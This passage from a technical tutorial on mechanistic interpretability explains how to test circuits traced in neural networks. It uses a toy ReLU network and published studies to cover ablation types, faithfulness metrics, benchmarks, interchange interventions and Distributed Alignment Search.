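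Meyes and colleagues interpret the additional errors as a sign that the two neurons are redundant, meaning that they represent the same features and either can replace the other. This would be an OR gate, but the results also fit another explanation. The network chooses the digit with the highest score, and a small loss of evidence does not change the choice. Two neurons could carry entirely different evidence for a 6, and the network might make a mistake only after losing both. The pairwise results show that the effect of losing both neurons differs from the sum of their individual effects, but explaining why would require further tests on the neurons' signals.

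Zero ablation may also have exaggerated the importance of some neurons. In a network without biases, a neuron that is active on almost every image can act as a bias. Removing it would lower accuracy even if its activity carried little information about the digit. Mean ablation would distinguish the loss of a bias from the loss of information.

The study connects first-layer neurons to digits, not to second-layer neurons. To find out which second-layer neurons neuron 12 drives, we would have to cut its connections to them one by one. The two layers have only 200 connections between them, so edge patching could test them all.

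### A neuron that indicates a path without controlling it

A neuron's activity can match a computation perfectly even if the neuron doesn't contribute to it. Suppose we add an aggregator a3 to the example network, with the same incoming weights and bias as a1 but outgoing weights of zero. Its activations are identical to a1's, so it is also active exactly when both pairs differ. Fixing a1 at 0 on the input (1, 0, 1, 0) changes both outputs, while fixing a3 at any value changes neither.

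Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, describes a possible case in GPT-2 Small. The MLP in the last of the model's twelve layers has 3,072 hidden neurons. Balogh identified seven that are active on most tokens (words or fragments of words) and one, neuron 2123, that is usually inactive when they are active. Neuron 2123 is active on 94.7% of tokens where none of the seven is active, but on only 0.5% of tokens where all seven are.

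Balogh then removed the output of the entire MLP. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, rose by 43.3% on tokens where none of the seven neurons was active and by 10.1% where all of them were. So neuron 2123 tends to be active when the MLP matters most. But because the intervention removed the whole MLP's output and used the seven neurons only to sort the tokens, it shows that their activity predicts the MLP's importance without showing that they or neuron 2123 cause it.

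Zeroing neuron 2123 changed perplexity by less than 0.1% at every level of agreement among the seven neurons, and holding it on where it would normally be inactive made no measurable difference. Balogh concludes that the neuron is diagnostic rather than causal, like a display that shows the votes in an election without affecting the result.

The network's architecture alone supports part of this conclusion. Neurons in the same layer do not feed each other, so neuron 2123 cannot switch the other 3,071 on or off, although Balogh elsewhere describes it as triggering the MLP's full computation. No layer follows this one, so the neuron can only add its own contribution to the model's final prediction.

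The ablation is less conclusive about that contribution, because other neurons might make the same one. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), a follow-up study, places neuron 2123 in a group of five. When it is strongly active, each of the other four is active at least 90% of the time, and all five push the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "and". Zeroing one could have little effect because four remain, and so could holding one on, if it takes several to change the prediction. As with the "at least two of three" gate, testing one neuron at a time can miss a real influence, even when each is tested both off and on.

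The follow-up includes the joint tests that this calls for.

| Neurons zeroed | Change in perplexity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The group of five | +0.2% | +0.1% to +0.4% |
| All 20 neurons that Balogh links to this path | +2.1% | +1.6% to +2.5% |

Removing the group of five has opposite effects on different tokens, which are lost in the average. Perplexity rises by 2.4% where few of the seven common neurons are active and falls by 0.4% where most of them are. The group therefore affects predictions on the tokens for which it is normally active, though far less than the MLP as a whole does. This fits Balogh's view that neuron 2123 is not a switch, but "not causal" is too strong a description of the group.

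Other details of the account are uncertain. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* reports that neuron 2123's activation exceeds 0.1 on 11.3% of tokens and exceeds 1 on 6.2%. *Darkness Visible* reports that it exceeds 1 on 11.3% of tokens, for the same model and collection of text. Balogh also did not find the pattern in layer 11 of two larger GPT-2 models. Layer 11 is not the last layer in those models, and Balogh predicts that a similar pattern will appear in their final layers, but has not tested this.

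*Darkness Visible* also compares attribution with intervention. Earlier researchers had used integrated gradients to find "knowledge neurons", which they believed stored facts. Balogh applied the method to the last MLP on 20 factual prompts and set the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each prompt to zero. This raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8 percentage points, though it should have lowered it if the neurons stored the facts. The probability fell noticeably on only one prompt.

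Balogh also patched the activations of such neurons from a prompt about one country's capital into a prompt about another's. In five attempts, the first country's capital never became the answer. Five attempts in one layer cannot show where the model stores facts, but the zeroing result shows that a high attribution score does not establish that a neuron supports the answer.

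## Checking the traced circuit against the network's behaviour

The methods so far give us a circuit for y_and, which consists of the sensors s1 to s4, the aggregator a1, and the connections through them. We check the whole circuit by running it alone. We give the network an input, replace every signal from outside the circuit, and compute the rest as usual. Here s5 is the only outside signal that reaches y_and. It is 0 on every binary input, so zero, mean and resample ablation all replace it with 0.

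The simplest score is the circuit error, the share of tested inputs on which the circuit and the network give different answers:

```
circuit error  =  inputs on which C and M disagree / inputs tested
```

Here M is the full network and C is the circuit. We count y_and as on when it is above 0.5. We compare the circuit's output with the network's output rather than the correct answer, so a good circuit also reproduces the network's mistakes.

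| Test | Result | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Run the circuit on all 16 binary inputs | Agrees on all 16 | The circuit is enough to produce y_and on these inputs |
| Remove s2 from the circuit and repeat | Disagrees on 2 of 16 | The circuit needs s2 |
| Run both on (2, 2, 2, 2) | Network 19, circuit 0 | The circuit fails on some other inputs |
| Fix s5 at 1 on (0, 0, 0, 0) | Network 4, circuit 0 | The network has a connection that the circuit lacks |

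The two errors in the second test are on (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), where s2 carries the signal from the first pair. The last two tests both expose s5. To find (2, 2, 2, 2), we need to know or guess what activates s5, but we can fix s5 at 1 without knowing any such input. Barez and colleagues point out that parts outside a circuit may still matter by handling edge cases, as s5 does.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

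Circuit error measures only how well the circuit works alone. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) proposed three criteria that cover more:

```
faithfulness    |F(M) - F(C)|                    small
completeness    |F(C \ K) - F(M \ K)|            small for every subset K of C
minimality      |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) - F(C \ K)|    for every v in C, large for some K
```

A complete circuit gets about the same average score on the task as the whole network, even when we remove the same neurons from both. In a minimal circuit, removing any neuron changes the average score, though for some neurons the change may appear only after we have removed certain others.

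The y_and circuit meets all three criteria on binary inputs. If F is the average of y_and, both the network and the circuit score 0.25. Removing any of the 32 subsets of the circuit's five neurons from both the network and the circuit leaves their scores equal, because s5 is always silent. Removing any one sensor from the circuit lowers its score to 0.125, and removing a1 lowers it to 0. A circuit that also included s5 would not be minimal, because removing s5 would never change the score.

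The definitions of completeness and minimality use subsets because neurons can be redundant. For example, the earlier circuit for y_or keeps s1 and omits s3. On (1, 0, 1, 0), with K = {s1} removed from both, that circuit gives 0 and the network gives 1, so the incompleteness score is 1, as large as the output itself. Adding s3 makes the circuit complete on this input. Removing s1 from the larger circuit has an effect only when K contains s3, but that is enough for s1 to pass the minimality test.

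*Interpretability in the Wild* applied the criteria to a circuit of attention heads in GPT-2 small, for the earlier task of completing a sentence with the right name. F was the average difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. The full model's F was 3.56 and the circuit's differed by 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's F.

Completeness was harder to establish. When the researchers removed all the heads that copy the name to the output, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. They couldn't test every subset, so they tried random subsets and whole groups of similar heads, and found only small incompleteness scores. A greedy search then found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original difference. A simpler circuit, which left out the backup heads and the heads that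 make the right answer less likely, differed from the model by only 0.1, so it looks better when judged by faithfulness alone, even though it is less complete.

Later researchers often divide by the size of the effect they are explaining. Arora and colleagues use the formula

```
f(C)  =  (m(C) - m(∅)) / (m(M) - m(∅))
```

where m is the average output score and ∅ is the empty circuit, with everything ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the network, and 0 means that it does no better than the empty circuit. They measure completeness by removing the whole circuit from the network, and a perfect circuit leaves a score of 0. This takes only one test, but it can miss an omission. For the y_or circuit of s1, a1 and a2, removing the whole circuit silences both aggregators and gives a perfect 0, although the circuit lacks s3.

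Testing a circuit on its own and then removing it from the model can show redundancy. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports results for 16 circuits of 20 neurons each. Fourteen circuits reproduced at least 95% of the probability that the full model gave to the next word. Removing the circuit cut that probability to a fifth or less in 11 of the 16 cases. In some of the other five, the circuit was enough to produce the prediction, but the model still gave the word much of its original probability without it.

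Minimality can conflict with the other two criteria. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a circuit of 79 attention heads that kept about 60% of the model's margin for the right answer. A circuit of 189 heads did better than the intact model, while a random set did far worse. The paper acknowledges that its account is not the sparse circuit that minimality requires.

### How the choice of test changes the score

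All these scores depend on the inputs, the output measure and the ablation. To show how much, the table gives the scores of the y_and circuit without s2 for three ways of replacing s2. For the empty circuit, we replace all five sensors in the same way and let a1 compute its value from them.

| Replacement | Circuit error | f, inputs where both pairs differ | f, all 16 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2/16 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
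| Mean | 2/16 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| Resampled | 3/16 on average | 0.67 | undefined |

The same defective circuit can have an f anywhere from 0.5 to above 1. With mean ablation, s2 is always 0.25. This raises y_and by 0.25 on six inputs where it should be 0, which exactly offsets the two inputs where y_and is 0.75 too low. It also raises y_and to 1.25 on the two inputs where s1 is active and the second pair differs, which takes f above 1. With resampling, the empty circuit turns y_and on in a quarter of all runs, as the network does, but on the wrong inputs. The empty circuit and the network therefore have the same average y_and, so the formula for f divides by zero. Circuit error avoids both problems because it compares the circuit's answer with the network's on each input.

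Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, documented this sensitivity in published circuits. They list six choices behind any such test:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate nodes, connections or whole paths
- what replacement value to use
- which positions in the text to change
- whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
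- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made all the same choices.

Miller and colleagues then retested the circuit for completing the sentence with the right name. The original 87% came from mean ablation of whole heads at chosen positions in the text. When they ablated connections instead, the median rose well above 100%, although this version was closer to what the original researchers had claimed about the circuit. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%. Calculating the mean from more sentences also raised the scores.

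The result also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the conversion to percentages. If a network scores 4 and 1 on two prompts and a circuit scores 3 and 2, both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100% of the network's average score. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found substantially higher scores with the second method. They also found that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, a few of which had scores of tens of thousands of percent.

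One of Miller and colleagues' tests shows that the correct circuit can depend on the type of ablation. They used a tiny model compiled from a program rather than trained, so its workings were known. One of its connections carries only the position of each character in the text, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but resampling replaces it with an identical value, so the connection can be left out. Earlier researchers had tested three search methods that use resampling by comparing their results with the circuit for zero ablation, and all three seemed to make mistakes. All three were perfect when compared with the circuit for resampling. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not define a best circuit until we also specify the ablation and the output measure.

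The choice of prompts matters just as much. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives scores for GPT-2 circuits that contain 5% of the model's connections. A circuit found on sentences about two people scored 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three. The circuit performed poorly even on the two-person sentences, but the drop is large. Another circuit, found on a version of the task with letters, scored 0.42 on the two-person sentences, higher than the circuit found on those sentences.

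We can also use a circuit to predict behaviour on new inputs. The circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* finds the right name partly by detecting which name appears twice. The researchers therefore expected the model to make more errors if both names appeared twice, and tested this by adding a sentence that repeated the right name. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. This is good evidence that duplicate detection matters, though the researchers admit that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit.

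### Statistical tests of published circuits

A score of 87% is hard to judge without knowing what a poor circuit would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore turned the criteria into statistical tests. Three of these are strict:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit should score higher than the model on about half of the inputs. They allowed 40% to 60%.
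- **Independence.** After we remove the circuit, the scores of what is left should be statistically unrelated to those of the full model.
- **Minimality.** Every connection in the circuit should matter more than most useless ones. To find out how much useless connections matter, they added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing a new connection.

They tested two circuits compiled from programs and four that researchers had found in trained models. In the induction task, a model continues a pattern from earlier in the text. In the docstring task, it names the next variable in a Python function's documentation, and in the greater-than task, it completes a range of years with a later year.

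| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Choosing the right name | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The failures on minimality meant that Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the circuit for names, with little loss of faithfulness. These two circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits with 30%.

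The equivalence test counts how often the circuit beats the model but not by how much, so large errors in both directions can balance. Taken literally, it would also fail our y_and circuit, which ties with the network on every binary input and so never beats it. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure because it only means the test found no defect, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a defect.

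Shi and colleagues also compared the damage from ablating a circuit with that from ablating other parts of the model. On the names and greater-than tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model when the replacement values came from similar inputs. This did not happen with zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from ablating a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

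### Benchmarks for circuit-finding methods

By 2025, researchers had many ways to find circuits but no standard way to compare them. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, fixed the tasks, the models and the replacement inputs. They also avoided having to choose one circuit size. Each method supplies circuits of many sizes, and two scores summarize the curve of f:

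```
CPR  =  area under f as the circuit grows          higher is better
CMD  =  area between f and 1 as the circuit grows  0 is best
```

CPR (circuit performance ratio) measures how well a method finds the parts that help a model do the task, while CMD (circuit-model distance) measures how closely the method's circuit reproduces what the model does, including the effect of parts that work against the answer. If we leave a1 out of the circuit for y_or, the circuit outputs 2 instead of 1 when both pairs differ, so f is 2 on those inputs. This raises CPR but makes CMD worse. CMD is the better choice for tracing a network's wiring.

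The table gives CMD for two language models on the task with names. The last column gives the AUROC for a model trained to contain a known circuit. AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection from the circuit above a randomly chosen one from outside it, so guessing gives about 0.5.

| Method | GPT-2, CMD | Qwen-2.5, CMD | Known circuit, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
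| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| With integrated gradients, along inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| With integrated gradients, along activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Exact patching does surprisingly badly on Qwen and on the known circuit, where faster estimates of the same effects do well. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run exact patching on too few examples because it is slow. They also note that it measures each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. Attribution patching also measures connections separately, so this cannot fully explain the poor results.

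Later the same year, the benchmark was used in a competition. As Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, three teams entered the part on circuits. One averaged the scores of several methods. Another discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. On the task with names, both approaches got CMD scores between 0.01 and 0.04, about as good as the best earlier ones, which had left little room for improvement. The second approach was less reliable on multiple-choice questions, where its CMD for Llama 3.1 was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for ordinary attribution patching.

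A high score on such a benchmark is useful only if better circuits score higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this with pairs of equal-sized circuits that four search methods found in language models. They measured each circuit's faithfulness by KL divergence from the model's predicted probabilities, and how often the circuit gave the model's answer on new prompts. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the more faithful circuit gave the model's answer less often.

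Geng and colleagues made other pairs by swapping connections in published circuits, and the choice of ablation again made a large difference. On the greater-than task, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 4.4% of pairs with resampling and 53.4% with zero ablation. In those zero-ablation pairs, the higher-scoring circuit agreed with the model 25.5 percentage points less often than the other, on average.

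Geng and colleagues blame the replacement signals. When we ablate everything outside a circuit, its neurons receive unusual inputs, so the circuit may score well because it handles those inputs rather than because it works as the model does. To support this, they took 100 persistent misjudgements and restored some of the model's normal signals, which reversed 96 of them. But they had selected those cases, and they used resampling to measure agreement with the model's answers, which favours faithfulness scores that also use resampling. Some of the conflict also comes from the measures themselves, since a small change in probability can reverse a close decision, while a larger change can leave the answer the same when the decision isn't close.

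Comparing a method's circuits with known ones avoids these problems, but only for artificial models. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to recognize circuits in models whose circuits were known by construction. Its median AUROC on 16 new cases was 0.946. They caution that there is no established way to obtain a unique, correct circuit for a real transformer, so the result may not hold for real transformers.

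### Testing a proposed algorithm

We can use a circuit to identify which neurons matter, but we usually also want to know what they compute. Let D1 mean "x1 and x2 differ" and D2 mean "x3 and x4 differ". The natural claim is that the network computes y_and as D1 AND D2. To support it, we need to show that something inside the network serves as D1 in the computation, because many algorithms give the same outputs and checking the outputs alone can't distinguish between them.

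The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing one of its variables always has the same effect as changing the matching neurons. An interchange intervention tests this on two inputs, a base and a source. For D1, it has three steps:

1. Run the algorithm on the base input, but give D1 the value it has on the source input. The result is the prediction.
2. Run the network on the base input, but give the neurons that stand for D1 the values they have on the source input.
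3. Check whether the network's output matches the prediction.

For example, suppose the base is (0, 0, 1, 0) and the source is (0, 1, 0, 0). D1 is true on the source and D2 is true on the base, so the algorithm predicts that y_and is on. If s1 and s2 together stand for D1, we set them to their source values, 0 and 1. Then a1 is ReLU(0 + 1 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 1, as predicted. If s1 alone stands for D1, we set it to 0 and leave s2 at its base value, 0. Then a1 is 0, and the prediction fails.

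Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests in which the network matches the prediction. The sixteen binary inputs form 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of base and source. With D1 mapped to s1 and s2, the sum of the two sensors is 1 when the source's first pair differs and 0 when it matches. So a1 is on exactly when D1 is true on the source and D2 is true on the base. This matches the prediction for all 256 pairs, so the IIA is 1.

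With D1 mapped to s1 alone, the network fails in three kinds of case.

| Base, second pair | Base, (x1, x2) | Source, (x1, x2) | Pairs of inputs | Prediction | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 × 4 = 8 | off | on |
| Differs | (0, 1) | Equal | 2 × 8 = 16 | off | on |
| Differs | Anything except (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 6 × 4 = 24 | on | off |

That makes 48 failures, so the IIA is 208/256, or 13/16. In the first two rows, s2 stays on as in the base input when it should have turned off, and in the third it stays off when it should have turned on.

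An IIA of 13/16, about 81%, is poor because an intervention that does nothing can score almost as well. If we map D1 to s5, which is always 0 on binary inputs, the network still matches the prediction in 192 of the 256 cases (75%), because the output should not change in those cases. The 64 cases where the output should change are more informative.

| D1 mapped to | Correct, all 256 pairs | Correct, the 64 pairs where the output should change |
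|---|---|---|
| s1 and s2 | 256 | 64 |
| s1 | 208 | 32 |
| s5 | 192 | 0 |

The same test shows that the misleading formula from the first section, a1 = ReLU(a2 − 1), does not describe the wiring. Giving a2 its value from the source never changes y_and, but it would make y_and match the source if the formula were right. The IIA is 160/256, and the 160 matches are all pairs where the base and source already have the same answer.

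Barez and colleagues describe a related method called causal scrubbing. We replace activations with those from inputs that are equivalent under the proposed explanation, and check that the behaviour stays the same. For example, we could run the network on (1, 0, 1, 0) with values taken from (0, 1, 0, 0), since D1 is true on both. Replacing s1 and s2 together leaves y_and on, but replacing s1 alone turns it off.

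Even an IIA of 1 does not cover (2, 2, 2, 2), where D1 AND D2 is false and the network outputs 19. It also does not single out one algorithm, because "count the pairs that differ and check whether the count is 2" gets an IIA of 1 too if we map the count to all four sensors. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) notes that earlier work on causal abstraction had shown that one network can have several valid higher-level descriptions.

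Mueller and colleagues include tests of this kind in their benchmark. One tests whether a model adds by carrying a 1. The base might be 17 + 25, where the ones digits add to 12 and carry a 1, and the source 30 + 47, where nothing carries. Replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32. They tried several ways of choosing which part of the model's activations represents the carry, including learned directions that combine many neurons. The best IIA at any layer was 66% for Llama 3.1 and 46% for Gemma 2, and they judged the Gemma results no better than chance.

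For multiple-choice questions, by contrast, they proposed that the model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. The best IIA for the position was 96% in Gemma 2 and 93% in Llama 3.1, which strongly supports this proposal. The poor results for addition are harder to interpret, because the models may not carry a 1 at all, or they may do so in a part of the network that the researchers did not match to the carry. In the example network, the algorithm was right, but s1 alone got only 13/16 because half of D1 was in another neuron.

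## When a signal is not confined to one neuron

In the example network, we could map D1 to the right neurons because we knew that its signal was the sum s1 + s2. In a trained network, a signal may spread over many neurons in unequal amounts that we don't know in advance, so we need to find the right combination of neurons. Unrelated signals can also share neurons, which is called superposition. We then also have to work out which of the apparent connections between the signals are useful.

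### Patching a combination of neurons

We can describe a combination of neurons by a direction d, a list with one number for each neuron in the layer, scaled so that the squares add up to 1. If h is the list of activations, the value of the signal is the weighted sum d·h. To patch only this signal, we calculate

```
new h  =  h_base + (d·h_source - d·h_base) · d
```

The signal takes its value from the source input, while every combination perpendicular to d keeps its value from the base input.

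To patch D1 in the example network, we set the weights in d to 1/√2 for s1 and s2 and to 0 for the other sensors. The patch takes s1 + s2 from the source and keeps s1 − s2 from the base. Both aggregators depend on these two sensors only through their sum, so the network matches the algorithm D1 AND D2 on all 256 pairs of inputs. Patching both neurons completely gave the same score, but patching only along d also shows that the difference s1 − s2 is irrelevant to D1.

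The patch can also produce activations that no input could produce. If x1 is 0 and x2 is 1 in the base and the source's first pair matches, s1 becomes −0.5, which a ReLU neuron never outputs, and s2 becomes 0.5. These activations do no harm here because the aggregators use only the sum, but they can mislead us in other cases.

The tiny true-or-false network from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* shows a case where no whole neuron is the right unit. It computes whether two inputs are both 1:

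```
h1 = 0.94·x1 - 0.34·x2
h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2
output = h1 + h2 - 1.8        (true if above 0)
```

If h1 represented the first input, x1, then patching h1 from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1) would make the network answer "true". But the patch changes h1 only to 0.60 and leaves h2 at 0.94, so the output is −0.26, which means "false". The combination 0.94·h1 + 0.34·h2 equals x1 exactly, and patching along it raises the output to 0.08, which means "true".

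### Distributed Alignment Search

The same paper introduced Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which learns such directions by training. It works as follows:

1. Choose an algorithm to test, a layer of the network, and the number of directions for each variable of the algorithm.
2. Start with a rotation matrix R, which re-expresses the layer's activations in new coordinates, and assign some of these coordinates to each variable.
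3. Run the network on a base and a source input. Rotate both sets of activations, copy the chosen coordinates from the source into the base, rotate back, and finish the run.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction and adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the error. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs, then measure the IIA.

The patch in step 3 is

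```
new h  =  Rᵀ ( (1 - m) · R h_base  +  m · R h_source )
```

where m is 1 for the coordinates we copy and 0 for the rest. If R leaves the axes unrotated, this is ordinary patching of whole neurons.

Standard DAS requires choosing the number of directions by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a variant that learns this number during training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general form, in which any learnable, invertible function can replace the rotation.

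The main test of DAS on an MLP used hierarchical equality, the task mentioned earlier of judging whether the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. The researchers trained a ReLU network until it made no errors, then tested whether it computes the equality of each pair separately and compares the results. Guessing would give an IIA of about 0.5.

| What stands for the two equality relations | IIA in the first hidden layer |
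|---|---|
| Learned directions, 16 neurons per layer | 0.88 to 1.00 |
| Learned directions, 32 neurons per layer | 0.93 to 0.99 |
| Whole neurons closest to the learned directions | 0.73 |
| Best group of adjacent neurons | 0.60 |

The ranges reflect different numbers of directions, and more directions generally gave a higher IIA. The perfect score is strong evidence that the first layer carries both relations in a form that later layers use. The comparison with whole neurons is weaker evidence, because the search for the best group covered only adjacent neurons and the order of neurons in an MLP is arbitrary. If we listed our sensors as s1, s3, s2, s4, a search of adjacent pairs would never try s1 with s2. The published scores are also the best of three runs on the training pairs, although a rotation of 16 or 32 neurons has few parameters for memorizing 640,000 examples.

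In the second hidden layer, the IIA for the two relations fell to between 0.51 and 0.67, and in the third it was close to chance. The network may have already combined the relations into an answer by then. The aggregator a1 also combines its inputs in the example network, so we can't recover D1 from a1 alone.

Even with a perfect IIA, it can be unclear what a direction represents. Directions that seem to represent "the first two objects are equal" might instead store both objects, with later layers comparing them. To check, the researchers trained a second rotation inside the learned directions to look for the identity of the first object. It scored 0.51, so they found no sign of the object itself.

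The same check had the opposite result in BERT, a language model that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They found directions with an IIA of 1.00 for the relation between two words, such as "dog" and "mammal". But a second rotation separated these directions into the identities of the two words with an IIA of 0.97, so the directions were closer to a record of both words than to a record of their relation.

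They also applied DAS to networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the equality task. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 inputs, because there was so much random structure to search. A high IIA is therefore more convincing in a narrow layer than in a very wide one.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

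Patching along a direction can change the output through neurons that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* A direction is *disconnected* if changing it never affects the output, and *dormant* if it could affect the output but hardly varies on real inputs. Patching along either one alone has little or no effect. Patching along a direction that combines them can change the output, because the disconnected part differs between the two inputs and the patch copies that difference into the dormant part.

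In the example network, the difference s1 − s2 is disconnected because neither aggregator depends on it, and s5 is dormant on binary inputs. The table shows the result of patching from (1, 0, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 0, 0). At most one pair differs in each input, so y_and is normally 0 on both.

| What we patch | s1, s2, s5 afterwards | Pre-activation of a1 | y_and |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 0, 0 | −1 | 0 |
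| The whole first layer | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The direction of s1 − s2 | 1/2, −1/2, 0 | −1 | 0 |
| s5 | 0, 0, 0 | −1 | 0 |
| The direction of s1 − s2 + s5 | 1/3, −1/3, 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The combined direction activates y_and by setting s5 to 1/3, a value s5 never takes on binary inputs. A search for directions that activate y_and would score this one well, even though the network doesn't normally use it to compute the answer.

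Disconnected directions are unavoidable when a layer feeds a smaller one. In this network, five sensors feed two aggregators, so at least three independent directions have no effect. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer has 3,072 hidden neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, which leaves at least 2,304 independent disconnected directions.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They used DAS to find a direction in one MLP layer for the order in which the two names appear. They measured the percentage of the model's preference for the right name that a patch removed, so 0% means no change and a negative number means the preference grew.

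| What they patched | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| All neurons in the MLP layer | −8% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% |

Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect, and patching the whole layer had no such effect. By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output) removed 140.7% of the preference, and most of that effect remained in a similar test.

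Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such directions exist but reject the word "illusion". They regard the directions as facts about the geometry of a network's representations, and argue that the test for them can reject good explanations. Their example is a toy network from the original paper, which copies its input x to its output:

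```
h = (x, 0, x)        output = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3
```

The third neuron, h3, carries the signal. The suspicious direction combines the disconnected h1 with the dormant h2. Patching along it from x = 5 into x = 1 gives h = (3, 2, 1) and an output of 5, the same output we would get by patching h3.

But h3 has a disconnected part too, because we can change h2 and h3 together so that their effects cancel. When Wu and colleagues removed this part, patching with the remainder moved the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full effect, so h3 looks like an illusion by this test.

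The result depends on whether the remainder is rescaled. Makelov and colleagues used it at its reduced length, but the patching formula requires a direction of length 1. If we rescale the remainder, the output is 5 again. The suspicious direction keeps 40% of its effect without rescaling and all of it with rescaling, so neither version of the test singles it out in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in that network, since rotating the hidden layer would swap the roles of the directions. The GPT-2 results are better evidence for their position.

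Wu and colleagues dispute those results as well. The direction in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch can halve a tiny preference without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such partial effects matter because several components often share a signal, and three with effects of this size would be enough to change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticize a separate experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

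Wu and colleagues repeated the search and also got an IIA of about 4% in the MLP layer and about 70% in the residual stream. Neither group thinks that this MLP layer normally carries the order of the names, but they disagree about whether a pathway that real inputs do not activate tells us something about the network. For tracing a circuit, such a pathway is like the connection from s5 to a1, which exists but plays no part on binary inputs.

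*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) describes a more general check, which compares the effect of patching a learned direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. The paper proves that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. In the example network, patching the whole first layer raises the pre-activation of a1 by 1. Patching only the combined direction raises it by 5/3, and the rest of the patch would lower it by 2/3.

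Such excesses are common in language models. On movie reviews, DAS found a single direction in the last state before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B that had three times the effect of replacing the entire input. Ordinary DAS training keeps rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

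By this standard, both directions in GPT-2 had inflated effects, including the one that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine. Patching the whole residual stream removed 123.6% of the preference, less than the 140.7% for the direction. So a larger effect is not better evidence for a direction, though an excess does not prove that the direction is irrelevant.

### When several signals share the same neurons

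Suppose we know the directions of the signals in both layers. We can then calculate a weight between two signals instead of two neurons:

```
weight from signal A to signal C  =  r_C · W2 · w_A
```

The writing direction w_A lists how much A adds to each first-layer neuron, and the reading direction r_C lists how much each second-layer neuron counts towards C. If A and C are each confined to one neuron, each direction has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the formula returns one entry of W2.

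Consider four first-layer neurons that carry six signals, each written to a different pair of neurons:

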